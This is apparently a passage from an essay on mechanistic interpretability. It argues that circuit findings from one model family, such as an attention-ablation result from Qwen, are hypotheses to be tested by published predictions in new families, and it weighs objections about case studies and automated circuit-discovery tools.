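> In transformers with grouped-query attention and 1 to 10 billion parameters, ablating one set of shared keys and values will remove at least 80 per cent of the preference for the right name. Ablating any other set in the same layer will remove less than 20 per cent. The claim fails if either prediction is false in two or more of five new model families.

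The hypothesis came from Qwen, so it could be tested on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, but not on a DeepSeek model built from Qwen's weights.

A test is worth running only if the rival explanation predicts something different. Suppose a new model family has a 90 per cent chance of showing the pattern if the hypothesis is true, but a 30 per cent chance if the rival explanation is true and the pattern comes from Qwen's particular training. One success then favours the hypothesis by 3 to 1, and successes in three independent families favour it by 27 to 1. One failure favours the rival by 7 to 1, since 0.7/0.1 = 7. Testing whether the new models can solve the task would not help, because both explanations predict that they can.

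Published predictions would also build up a track record. Athéa and Heck note that medical researchers sometimes rely on one when they don't know the mechanism in humans. If earlier drugs had similar effects in mice and people, they infer that a related drug probably will too. Similarly, if 14 of 20 predictions from small models had held in new model families, researchers would have a rough basis for confidence in the next one. They would still have to assume that frontier models resemble those families, so a track record would only partly solve the problem of the extrapolator's circle.

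### Two objections to seeking generality

Trott argues that most of the field wants general findings, in reply to the objection that interpretability needs only case studies. Case studies also require extrapolation. A researcher who studies one deployed model tests it on a few hundred prompts and draws conclusions about millions of others. Developers also keep training their models, and Tigges and colleagues' results show that an attention head can stop performing its function during training. Even someone who cares about a single product therefore needs to know which findings will still hold after the next update.

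The other objection is that automated tools will make generalising unnecessary by analysing every new model. They are already quick. With *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit that Seth and colleagues tested on six model families, one search for a circuit took 86 to 366 seconds. Anyone with a model's weights should run such a search before relying on evidence from other models.

An automated search for circuits needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Someone also has to specify the behaviour in advance, and the results can mislead. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that when researchers mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms, the standard methods returned a single circuit that combined both and scored about as well as the separate circuits. A researcher who already knew from other models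 that the tasks use different mechanisms would have had reason to question that result. Knowledge from other models is therefore useful for checking automated tools as well as for interpreting what they find.

### Verdict: adapt Steel's method and test it by prediction

A finding from one group of models is only a hypothesis about any other model, and researchers should publish it as one. When the weights are available, Steel's method is a good way to form the hypothesis. Researchers should work out the mechanism in a small model, list the stages where a larger or differently designed model is likely to differ, and check those first. They should not rely on a single stage thought to be decisive, because a model may reach the same answer another way.

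Biologists usually can't create a new species to test an extrapolation, but AI developers release new model families every few months. Interpretability researchers should therefore be stricter than biologists and call a mechanism general across families only after it has passed a published test in at least one new family.

For closed and future models, outsiders should estimate the probability that the mechanism is present and name the examined models they based the estimate on. They should lower the estimate when the target model is much larger than those models or has a different design. If a safety decision depends on whether a particular closed model has the mechanism, extrapolation is not enough, and the developer should test for it.
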